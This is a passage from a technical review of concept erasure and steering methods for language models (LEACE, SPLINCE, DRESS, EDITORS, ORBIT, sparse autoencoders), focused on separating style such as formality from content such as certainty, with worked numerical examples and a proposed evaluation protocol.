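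| Formal, hedged (1) | (2, 0) | (1, −0.5) |
| Informal, confident (1) | (0, 2) | (1, 2.5) |
| Informal, hedged (3) | (0, 0) | (1, 0.5) |

The formal and informal texts now both average (1, 1). The average squared change is 1.25, compared with 1.4 for an ordinary projection around the same midpoint.

If LEACE set formality to 1 everywhere and left certainty alone, the formal texts would still average 1.5 for certainty and the informal ones 0.5, so a classifier could guess formality from certainty and be right about six of the eight texts. To prevent this, LEACE lowers the certainty of the formal texts and raises that of the informal ones. Erasing all linear information about formality therefore conflicts with changing only formality when the two properties are correlated.

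He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove how far the conflict goes. If formality and certainty are correlated, no edit can do all three of the following:

- remove all linear information about formality across the whole collection;
- remove it among texts with the same certainty label;
- keep a linear signal for certainty.

In the example, LEACE keeps confident and hedged texts apart, so it cannot meet the second criterion. Among the confident texts, the formal ones are now at 1.5 and the informal one is at 2.5, so a classifier could distinguish formal from informal.

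He and colleagues tested their theory on images. In one collection of chest X-rays, 88% of those with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE was applied to erase information about the tube, attackers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The proofs also apply to vectors from text, but the size of the effect may differ.

An edit must sacrifice more of the other content when that content is more strongly correlated with the style. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a test of nonlinear steering in which the error in preserving other content rose smoothly from 0.011 to 0.206 as the researchers tied that content more closely to the concept. Editing formality should therefore do much less harm to certainty if the two are weakly correlated than if they are strongly correlated.

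The LEACE theorem has other limits. It covers only linear classifiers, so a nonlinear classifier or the model's own later layers might still recover the label. It holds exactly only for the data used to fit the edit. LEACE also minimizes the change to the vectors, which does not necessarily minimize the change to their meaning. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) points out that the method does not account for what the vectors will be used for.

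Still, the amount of damage can depend heavily on the method. *LEACE* erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of several language models. It fitted each layer's edit after applying the earlier ones, because each edit changes the input to later layers. For LLaMA 7B, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method, SAL. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Anyone who had used only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the model depended on parts of speech.

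### Why classifiers pick up correlated features

In another family of methods, a researcher trains a linear classifier, or "probe", to recognise a concept, projects out the direction it uses, and repeats this until new probes can no longer recognise the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) explains why this also deletes correlated features.

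A probe will use a correlated feature if that makes it more accurate. Kumar and colleagues prove that it can also do so when the concept's own features already allow perfect accuracy, because training rewards a wide gap between the two classes. Suppose each text has a score for formality and a score for a correlated feature, and the hardest texts to tell apart are a formal one at (1, 0.5) and an informal one at (−1, −0.5). Formality alone separates them by 2, but the direction (2, 1)/√5, which combines both features, separates them by about 2.24, so training favours that direction.

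Projecting out that mixture removes some certainty and leaves some formality behind. The next probe detects the remaining formality, and projecting out its direction removes that too. If the space had only two dimensions, nothing would be left after this second round.

To test this, the researchers trained classifiers that did not use a concept and then removed the concept from the activations. Ideally, this would have made no difference. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "never", which are common in contradictions. Whenever the presence of these words was correlated with contradiction, repeated removal eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

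Stopping early did not solve the problem. On an artificial dataset, the classifier was more sensitive to the concept when accuracy first began to drop than it had been before the removal. Accuracy on that dataset eventually fell to chance even when the labels were uncorrelated, so many rounds of projection can destroy useful information by themselves.

Removing a concept can make a model worse at a task even if the model never used the concept, as happened with Kumar and colleagues' classifiers. Researchers nevertheless often conclude from such a decline that the model relied on the concept. Similarly, if removing a formality direction changes how certain a model sounds, the direction may have contained certainty from the start, so the change doesn't prove that the model uses formality to decide how certain to be.

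### Right angles depend on how you measure them

One way to remove the overlap between two directions is to make them orthogonal. Whether they are orthogonal depends on the inner product, the rule for calculating lengths and angles. Researchers usually use the dot product, but *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that nothing in a model's training objective favors it over other inner products.

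The argument concerns the last step of a language model, which scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of the final activation with that word's vector. If the direction (1, 0) among the word vectors represents formality and (0, 1) represents certainty, an activation of (2, 3) has a dot product of 2 with the formality direction and 3 with the certainty direction.

In a second model, the formality direction is still (1, 0), but the certainty direction is (1, 1) and the same text has the activation (2, 1). The dot products are again 2 and 3. If all the other vectors change to match, the two models give identical predictions for every text, yet the angle between the formality and certainty directions is 90 degrees in the first model and 45 degrees in the second.

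The second model also shows why a direction that *reads* a property may be the wrong one for *steering* it:

| Edit to the second model | New activation | Formality | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| Add (1, 0), the reading direction for formality | (3, 1) | 3 | 4 |
| Add (1, −1) | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |

To change formality without changing certainty, a steering vector must be orthogonal to the direction used to read certainty. It doesn't have to be orthogonal to the vector used to steer certainty, or match the direction used to read formality.

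Park and colleagues propose a "causal inner product" under which any two concepts that can vary freely, such as language and gender, are orthogonal. They estimate it as

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

where C records how the word vectors vary together across the whole vocabulary. They assume that if someone picks a word at random from the vocabulary and it is French, this says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The same matrix turns a reading direction u into a steering vector, C⁻¹u.

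They tried this on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts. After "Long live the", adding the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king". In the same experiment, the vector did not change the relative probabilities of "King" and "king", so the edit changed gender without changing capitalisation.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critical online post, objects that the new inner product makes almost everything look orthogonal. The post applies it to words for joy and sadness, which ought to point in opposite directions, and to random groups such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". Both came out nearly orthogonal, and so did directions from an untrained set of word vectors. Orthogonality is therefore weak evidence that two concepts are independent in a model. This objection does not account for the "queen" result, which comes from an actual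 edit.

Ordinary angles also carry some information. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* gives theoretical reasons why training can make independent concepts nearly orthogonal under the usual dot product. But Park and colleagues' method covers only the final layer and concepts that can be changed by swapping one word for another. Formality and certainty often depend on whole phrases, and most style edits happen in the middle layers, where later layers can still mix two orthogonal directions. This is one reason the cosine between two steering vectors predicted side effects poorly in Ong and colleagues' experiments.

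### Do sparse autoencoders avoid the problem?

Sparse autoencoders, which Arad and colleagues used for steering, address the shortage of dimensions directly. They have far more features than an activation has numbers, and they learn to rebuild each activation from the few that are active. In the standard version, training minimises

error = ‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ × (sum of the feature values)

where λ sets how strongly training discourages large or numerous feature values.

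Penalising the sum of feature values can separate features that overlap for lack of space, but it can also lead training to merge properties that occur together. If formality and certainty always appear in the ratio 2 to 1, separate features for them would need values of 2 and 1, a total of 3. A single feature pointing along (2, 1) would reconstruct the activation just as well with a value of only √5, or about 2.24, so the penalty favours the mixed feature. Separate features become more useful when many texts have one property without the other.

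In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) searched Llama 3.1 8B for autoencoder features behind 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. For each phenomenon, they wrote 50 sentences that contained it and 50 near-copies that didn't, then looked for features that switched on only when it was present.

Even a carefully designed contrast can change some content as well as style. The near-copies were meant to keep the same truth conditions, but one turns "Her eyes shine like stars" into "Her eyes shine", which removes the comparison along with the simile.

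Jing and colleagues then turned selected features up or set them to zero while the model wrote. The effects of changing one feature were too small for people to notice easily, so GPT-4o judged whether the phenomenon had become more or less prominent. The table compares the selected features with random ones from the same layer.

| Phenomenon | More prominent when turned up (random features) | Less prominent when removed (random features) |
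|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 60% (32%) | 44% (20%) |
| Linking verbs | 52% (24%) | 48% (40%) |
| Causality | 32% (20%) | 40% (36%) |
| Simile | 72% (52%) | 48% (52%) |
| Past tense | 12% (4%) | 48% (44%) |

Politeness responded clearly in both directions, but removing the simile features had slightly less effect than removing random ones. Jing and colleagues suggest that several features control the same phenomenon, so others compensate when one is missing. They conclude that all the features they tested had clear causal effects. With only 50 trials per phenomenon, however, a difference of four points could easily be due to chance. The judge also assessed only the target phenomenon, so the experiment doesn't show whether the edits changed anything else.

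A feature that people can interpret isn't necessarily good for steering either. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each feature from examples, then use the description to predict which other texts would activate it. They measured steering by scoring how well the output expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently.

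The rank correlation between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, so the more interpretable autoencoder also steered better in roughly 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers then selected the features that most changed how confidently the model predicted the next word. This improved steering by about half compared with Arad and colleagues' output score, but the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero.

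The gap fits Arad and colleagues' finding that few features both detect a concept and produce it. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, also found that steering with such features was sensitive to layer, strength and context, and that features with similar themes were hard to tell apart.

Some evidence suggests that autoencoders keep different attributes apart. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared the 20 features chosen for one attribute, such as sentiment, with the 20 chosen for another, such as topic, in models that write text by diffusion instead of word by word. The sets shared 1.1 features on average and never more than five. The largest overlaps were in the early layers of the smaller models, which fits the idea that lack of space causes some of the overlap.

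But two edits can use different features and still affect each other's targets. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), researchers steered one concept at a time through autoencoder features and used probes to measure the others. Steering through each autoencoder they tested changed the intended concept and also significantly changed unrelated ones. Raising the correlation between concepts in the training data to as much as 0.9 left the pattern much the same, so the correlation was probably not the main cause. The experiment used existing language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, so it could not test whether they had learned to link the concepts during their own training.

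## Can a style be edited with less effect on the rest?

Researchers can probably reduce the side effects of a style edit, but only for content they have identified in advance. Two methods, DRESS and EDITORS, use example texts to separate style from content. A third, SPLINCE, protects a property the editor names, and a fourth, ORBIT, adjusts several styles together. All four did better than simpler methods on most of their own tests. None of the teams checked whether a style edit changed the certainty of claims, and only the SPLINCE team tested pronoun reference.

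### How DRESS narrows an edit

Ma and colleagues designed DRESS to change the style of a chatbot's answers without changing what they say. For Shakespearean English, the method has four steps:

1. Take about 2,000 replies from the plays and have GPT-4 put each into modern English with the same meaning. Have GPT-4 also rewrite about 2,000 ordinary chatbot answers in Shakespeare's style, so that the questions don't all come from plays.
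2. Run both versions through the model and record the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head, train a linear classifier to tell the two styles apart, and keep the 64 heads with the most accurate classifiers.
3. In each of these heads, subtract the output for the modern version from the output for the Shakespearean one, pair by pair. Apply singular value decomposition, which finds the directions, all at right angles, along which these differences are largest. Keep the top 16.
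4. While the model writes, add a multiple of each of the 16 directions to the head's output, and recalculate the multiples for every token.

For a head with output u, the edit is

u' = u + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α₁₆v₁₆

and the strength along each direction is

αⱼ = λ (1 + γⱼ) βⱼ

βⱼ is how far the average difference between the two styles extends along vⱼ. γⱼ is the cosine between vⱼ and the gap that separates the current output from the average Shakespearean one, so it is higher when the token still has further to go. λ sets the overall strength, which was 3 in the experiments.

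Suppose β is 1 for some direction. A token with γ = 0.5 gets a push of 3 × 1.5 × 1 = 4.5, while a token that has already overshot, with γ = −0.5, gets 3 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. A fixed strength would give both tokens a push of 3.

This works only if vⱼ points from modern towards Shakespearean English, but singular value decomposition can return either vⱼ or its opposite. With the opposite vector, β and γ for the first token become −1 and −0.5. The token moves only 1.5 in the right direction instead of 4.5, so the edit is smallest for the tokens that need to move furthest. The published algorithm has no step for choosing the sign, though the researchers' code may handle it.

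Ma and colleagues tested DRESS on Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat with 400 questions for each of two styles, Shakespeare and the 18th-century Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. In the table, "style" is the share of answers that a classifier placed in the target style. "Similarity" is the cosine between vectors for the edited and unedited answers, and "fluency" is based on perplexity. The overall score is the product of the three. TrFr is an earlier editing method that combines several directions.

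| Method | Shakespeare: style | Similarity | Fluency | Overall | *Red Chamber*: style | Similarity | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with three examples | 98.0 | 69.9 | 37.8 | 25.9 | 93.0 | 66.2 | 36.8 | 22.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 95.5 | 69.8 | 36.8 | 24.5 | 85.3 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 23.5 |
| TrFr | 99.3 | 70.8 | 38.2 | 26.8 | 99.0 | 69.7 | 33.9 | 23.4 |
| DRESS, fixed strength | 99.0 | 71.2 | 38.2 | 26.9 | 89.0 | 70.9 | 37.8 | 23.8 |
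| DRESS | 99.5 | 73.3 | 39.6 | 28.9 | 97.0 | 70.8 | 42.4 | 29.1 |

DRESS had the best overall score in both styles, but almost all of its lead came from adapting the strength. With a fixed strength it scored 26.9 and 23.8, barely above the best baselines at 26.8 and 23.5. The fixed version is the difference of means, restricted to 16 directions in each chosen head and multiplied by three. Selecting heads and directions alone therefore added little to the overall score. The paper does not report retuning the strength, λ, for the fixed version, so a poor choice of λ could explain part of the gap between the two versions.

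Adapting the strength also improved style and fluency more than meaning. On *Red Chamber*, style rose by 8 points and fluency by 4.6, while similarity fell from 70.9 to 70.8.

DRESS also scored higher than prompting on Llama 3 8B, with 32.7 against 28.0 on Shakespeare and 25.1 against 10.6 on *Red Chamber*, where prompting produced the style in only 38.8% of answers. With Qwen, about 40 pairs of *Red Chamber* texts were enough for DRESS to reach an overall score of 24.7, still above prompting. An internal edit may therefore be most useful for styles that a model knows too little about to imitate when prompted.

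### Does DRESS isolate style from meaning?

Ma and colleagues say that their method selects directions that capture style, and they offer plots as evidence. They picked one edited attention head at random and projected its outputs for both styles onto the top two of the 16 directions the method had kept. The two styles formed clearly different distributions. On the first two directions the method had left out, the distributions were nearly identical.

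The plots show that the chosen directions contain style, but they can't rule out that the directions also contain meaning, because every comparison is between two styles. To test for meaning, the researchers would have to hold the style fixed and vary the meaning. For example, they could project modern sentences with "may reduce" and with "reduces" onto the 16 directions and see whether the two groups separate.

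The method also assumes that the two texts in each pair mean the same thing, but some of the published pairs don't. One original insult ends "a Taylor made thee", and GPT-4's modern version says a tailor "must have" created the person, which turns a statement into an inference. In the other direction, GPT-4 turned a budget of $2,000 into "two thousand crowns" and the technology that powers a city into "magick". Subtracting one text from the other leaves these changes in meaning in the result.

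Whether such a change affects the edit depends on how consistent it is. Suppose the first number in a head's output tracks style and the second tracks certainty:

| Differences between the texts in two pairs | Directions found | Average difference along each (β) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (2, −1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 and 0 |
| (2, 1) and (2, 1) | (2, 1)/√5 | √5 |

In the first row, GPT-4 made one text more certain and the other less certain. Certainty has its own direction, but β is zero for that direction, so the edit doesn't move along it. In the second row, the Shakespearean version is always more certain. The only direction found mixes style and certainty, with one unit of certainty for every two units of style. Checking a few hundred pairs for certainty would show which row is closer to the real data.

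The similarity score is unlikely to reveal the problem, since hedges barely change the cosine similarity between two sentences. In one of the paper's examples, a user swears never to break an oath again. The unedited model's reply offers forgiveness and the hope that the user will keep this vow, while the edited model's reply accepts the vow. Both replies are friendly and on topic, but they express different degrees of trust.

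### Removing content while the model learns a style

In *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) start from content instead. They find directions that carry it and keep a model from using them while it learns about authors' styles:

1. Have GPT-4o mini turn each passage by the authors into short, neutral statements of fact.
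2. Fine-tune an adapter on these statements, so that it learns mostly content.
3. Apply singular value decomposition to the adapter's weights to find the k input directions to which it responds most.
4. Discard this adapter and train a new one on the original passages, with those k directions projected out of the activations that enter the edited attention modules.

If the columns of V are the k directions, the projection is

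x' = x − V Vᵀx

It stays in place when the finished model runs, and affects the model's original weights as well as the adapter. The researchers also tried the simpler approach of training an adapter normally and then removing the content directions from it. This was much less accurate at recognising authors, perhaps because the adapter had already mixed style with content.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B. For attribution, where the model has to name the author of a passage, they added a warm-up in which they trained an adapter on the original passages, with no content removed, before continuing training with the projection.

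| Method | 50 news writers | 50 bloggers | 30 literary authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.3% | 65.3% | 75.7% |
| EDITORS without the warm-up | 66.8% | 62.1% | 73.3% |
| EDITORS | 80.4% | 83.8% | 82.3% |

EDITORS, which removes content, improved accuracy by 7 to 18 points when the model had first learned from the full text, but without this warm-up it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The version without a warm-up may have had less training, which would make the comparison unfair to it. A control that removes k random directions after the same warm-up would show whether it matters that the removed directions carry content, but the paper does not report one.

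Some of the gains on other models may also reflect weak baselines. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B was right 52.5% of the time with 10 news writers and 74.4% with 50, although the 10 were a subset of the 50 and should have been easier. EDITORS raised accuracy by 40 points with 10 writers and by less than one point with 50.

For imitation, Wang and colleagues skipped the warm-up and asked for passages in the style of each of the 30 literary authors on seven set topics, such as a stranded group working together to survive. Six classifiers judged the style, and two models judged whether the passage covered the topic. A score called BLEU measured how much the wording overlapped with the author's own texts, so a high value suggests copying.

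| Method | Style | Requested content | Overlap with the author's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 10.8 | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.3 | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| EDITORS with the warm-up | 54.1 | 39.2 | 45.6 |
| EDITORS | 55.1 | 68.2 | 27.4 |

EDITORS did better than ordinary fine-tuning on all three measures. Removing content directions made the model follow the requested content more closely, presumably because it had learned fewer of the author's favourite subjects. GPT-4 kept to the topic almost perfectly but rarely sounded like the author.

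Four of the six style classifiers were EDITORS models, which could favour the method. Two independent style encoders gave it much lower scores, 22.7 and 19.5, but still ranked it first. The content evaluation was lenient because judges were told to accept a passage that clearly mentioned the idea anywhere. On a stricter automatic test, only 10.5% of the EDITORS passages implied the requested summary, compared with 16.2% for GPT-4 and 4.9% for ordinary fine-tuning.

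Raising k from 4 to 16 increased the content score from 54.7 to 69.5 and reduced overlap from 29.4 to 25.1, while style changed little. Attribution was also best at k = 16. The content adapter had only 16 directions in this test, so the experiment doesn't show at what point removing more directions would begin to do harm.

The neutral statements determine what counts as content, but they don't always preserve the original text's degree of certainty. In the paper's example, a character says that Jeanne "seems to have developed" remarkably. The extracted statement is that the character "noted" the development, which treats it as a fact. Because the content adapter isn't trained on the word "seems", the projection may not remove hedging from what the style adapter learns. An imitation could then copy the author's usual degree of certainty even when the requested content doesn't support it.

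The statements also keep some traces of the author. A model could still identify the news writer from them 52.8% of the time, compared with 2% by guessing. This may be because each journalist covers particular companies, but some of the traces could be stylistic, in which case the projection would remove style too.

### Protecting a named property

An editor who knows which property to protect can write it into the edit. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* extends LEACE, the method that erases all linear information about a property, with a second condition. The paper's first version calls the result SPLICE, and later work calls it SPLINCE. It looks for the matrix P that changes the activations least while satisfying

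P Σ(x, z) = 0 and P Σ(x, y) = Σ(x, y)

Σ(x, z) measures how the activations x vary with z, the property to erase, and Σ(x, y) measures how they vary with y, the property to protect. Suppose each property has two values, such as formal or informal for z and confident or hedged for y. The first condition then makes the average activations for formal and informal text equal, as in LEACE. The second leaves the difference between the confident and hedged averages unchanged.

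The eight texts from the LEACE example show what this does. Each text has two numbers, the first for formality and the second for certainty. Most of the formal texts are confident.

| Text | Before | After LEACE | After SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, confident (3) | (2, 2) | (1, 1.5) | (1.33, 1.67) |
| Formal, hedged (1) | (2, 0) | (1, −0.5) | (0, −1) |
| Informal, confident (1) | (0, 2) | (1, 2.5) | (2, 3) |
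| Informal, hedged (3) | (0, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (0.67, 0.33) |

Both methods give formal and informal texts the same average, (1, 1). Before the edit, confident texts were 2 points more certain than hedged ones on average. LEACE shrinks this gap to 1.5, and SPLINCE keeps it at 2.

But SPLINCE can still change the certainty of individual texts, because it only protects the average gap. The hedged formal text drops from 0 to −1 and the confident informal one rises from 2 to 3, both larger changes than with LEACE. The average squared change is also larger, at 1.67 compared with 1.25 for LEACE. An editor who wants to preserve the hedging in a particular sentence could therefore be worse off with SPLINCE.

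The second condition preserves both the size and the direction of the gap. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out that preserving only the size would be a weaker condition. In the example, the average confident text differs from the average hedged text by (1, 2). A difference of (2, 1) would have the same size, but most of it would be in formality.

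In its experiments on text-generating models, *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* tried to erase gender stereotypes about jobs from the last layer of three Llama models while keeping the gender that some job titles state. For example, "waitress" states a person's gender, while "plumber" only suggests it through a stereotype. The paper measured each influence as the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" grew when a job's score rose by one point, so 1 means no influence.

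| Model | Stereotype: unedited | LEACE | SPLINCE | Fact: unedited | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed the stereotype's pull towards "he", overshooting slightly. SPLINCE kept more of the factual influence than LEACE did. But although SPLINCE keeps a statistical relationship fixed in the activations, the factual influence on the model's behaviour still rose by more than half in the Llama 2 models and fell by almost a third in Llama 3 8B.

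In a second experiment, the models had to say whom a pronoun referred to, such as "he" in "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because he won the lottery". The researchers erased information about whether the correct answer fitted a stereotype and protected information about the correct profession. In two of the three models, SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other erasure methods did, especially where the answer went against the stereotype. An internal edit can therefore partly protect a model's ability to interpret pronouns, at least when the researchers have labelled examples.

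Nobody has tried using this method to erase formality while protecting certainty or reference. It sometimes fails in the middle layers, where most style edits take place. It also erases a style instead of adding one, so steering towards informality would need a separate step.

### Adjusting several styles at once

Someone who wants an answer to be both casual and cautious could add the directions for both tones, but these may overlap. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between the directions for five tones in one layer of Llama 3.2 3B. It was 0.46 between casual and empathetic and −0.45 between concise and expert, so adding the direction for one tone also strengthens or weakens another.

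ORBIT instead collects two directions for each tone, the difference of means and the main direction in which the pairs differ beyond it, and finds the subspace that contains them all. It splits each activation into a part inside this subspace and a part outside, rotates the inside part towards the requested tones and puts the two parts back together:

h' = ‖h_inside‖ t + h_outside

The target t has length one. ORBIT builds it by weighting each tone's direction according to how far the activation points away from that direction. It gives no weight to tones the activation already points towards.

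Suppose the first two numbers in an activation track casualness and caution, and the third tracks something else. For (−3, −4, 7), the weights are 3 and 4, and scaling them to length 1 gives t = (0.6, 0.8). The inside part, (−3, −4), has length 5, so the edit replaces it with 5t, which is (3, 4), and the result is (3, 4, 7). Both tones have improved, and the third number hasn't changed. The activation's total length is also the same, which helps to keep the text coherent.

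For (−3, 4, 7), however, only casualness gets any weight, and the result is (5, 0, 7). The activation was already cautious, and the rotation removed all of its caution. ORBIT overwrites everything inside the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. It may restore the caution at later tokens and layers, because it recalculates the weights each time. This recalculation does not protect a property that shares the subspace but is not on the list of requested tones.

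The next table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-4o-mini scored the tones from 0 to 10, and Ghasemi and colleagues averaged the results over every combination of the five tones.

| Tones requested | Unsteered | Adding the directions | ORBIT | Requested tones that improved with ORBIT | Change in the weakest tone with ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.80 | 5.75 | 6.11 | 97% | +2.89 |
| 2 | 5.06 | 5.72 | 5.94 | 55% | +0.29 |
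| 3 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.79 | 48% | −0.99 |

ORBIT did slightly better than adding the directions, but the gains shrank as the number of tones grew. With three tones, fewer than half of them improved, and in the two larger models, adding the directions gave slightly higher average scores than ORBIT.

The method can also raise one tone while lowering another. Steering towards a casual tone and away from an expert one raised casualness from 1.50 to 8.19 and lowered expertise from 7.31 to 1.41, but coherence fell from 94.7 to 84.4 out of 100.

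In these experiments, the prompts for "cautious" call for hedging and qualifications, while the prompts for its opposite call for "absolute certainty". But the judge scored only the requested tones and coherence, so the results don't show whether making an answer casual also made it less cautious. Scoring all five tones after every edit would show this without generating new text.

### A protocol for one edit

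Suppose someone wants to make information about medicines less formal by steering a model while it rewrites sentences. Rewriting is a good task for the test because each output has an original to compare it with. A thorough test would go as follows:

1. Fix the target. Decide how to measure informality, for example by having readers rate each sentence from 1 to 7, and how large a change is enough.
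2. Name the protected properties and choose a measure for each. For certainty, readers could estimate the probability of the claim after reading each version. For pronoun reference, they could say who took the drug and who felt better. Other questions should cover doses, side effects and anything else that must not change.
3. Build matched pairs. "Administration of the drug may reduce the frequency of migraine" goes with "The drug may reduce how often people get migraines". Include as many confident pairs as hedged ones, have readers check that certainty and reference match, and discard the pairs that fail.
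4. Test the direction before using it. Project formal sentences with "may reduce" and with "reduces" onto it. If the two groups separate, the direction still contains certainty.
5. Sweep the strength from zero until the text breaks down, using sentences that played no part in finding the direction. The zero setting is essential because unedited models often change certainty when they rewrite.
6. As a control, repeat the sweep with several random directions of the same length in the same layers.
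7. Write prompts that ask for slightly, moderately and very informal English, with and without an instruction to keep the certainty. Prompting has done better than most internal edits in the broadest comparisons, so an edit that can't match it has little practical use.
8. Report every setting, and compare methods where they produce the same amount of informality.

The last step matters because either method can look better when the two are compared at only one strength. The numbers below are invented to show how the results might look.

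| Setting | Gain in informality | Sentences with changed certainty | Sentences with changed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with no edit | 0 | 20% | 3% |
| Steering, low strength | 1.0 | 24% | 3% |
| Steering, medium strength | 2.0 | 35% | 6% |
| Steering, high strength | 2.4 | 60% | 15% |
| Random directions, medium strength | 0.1 | 22% | 4% |
| Mild prompt | 1.0 | 23% | 3% |
| Strong prompt | 2.0 | 28% | 4% |

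Steering and prompting are almost equally safe when they raise informality by one point. When they raise it by two points, steering changes the certainty of 35% of sentences and prompting changes that of 28%. With no edit, 20% change, so some of the side effect comes with informality itself, but steering adds 7 percentage points more than prompting. Increasing the steering strength from medium to high adds only 0.4 points of informality and nearly doubles the changes in certainty.

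A gap of 7 points could easily be due to chance with 200 sentences per setting, but with 1,000 it would be more than three times its standard error. The report should also count increases and decreases in certainty separately, because an edit that overstates 15% of claims and understates another 15% may leave the average certainty unchanged.
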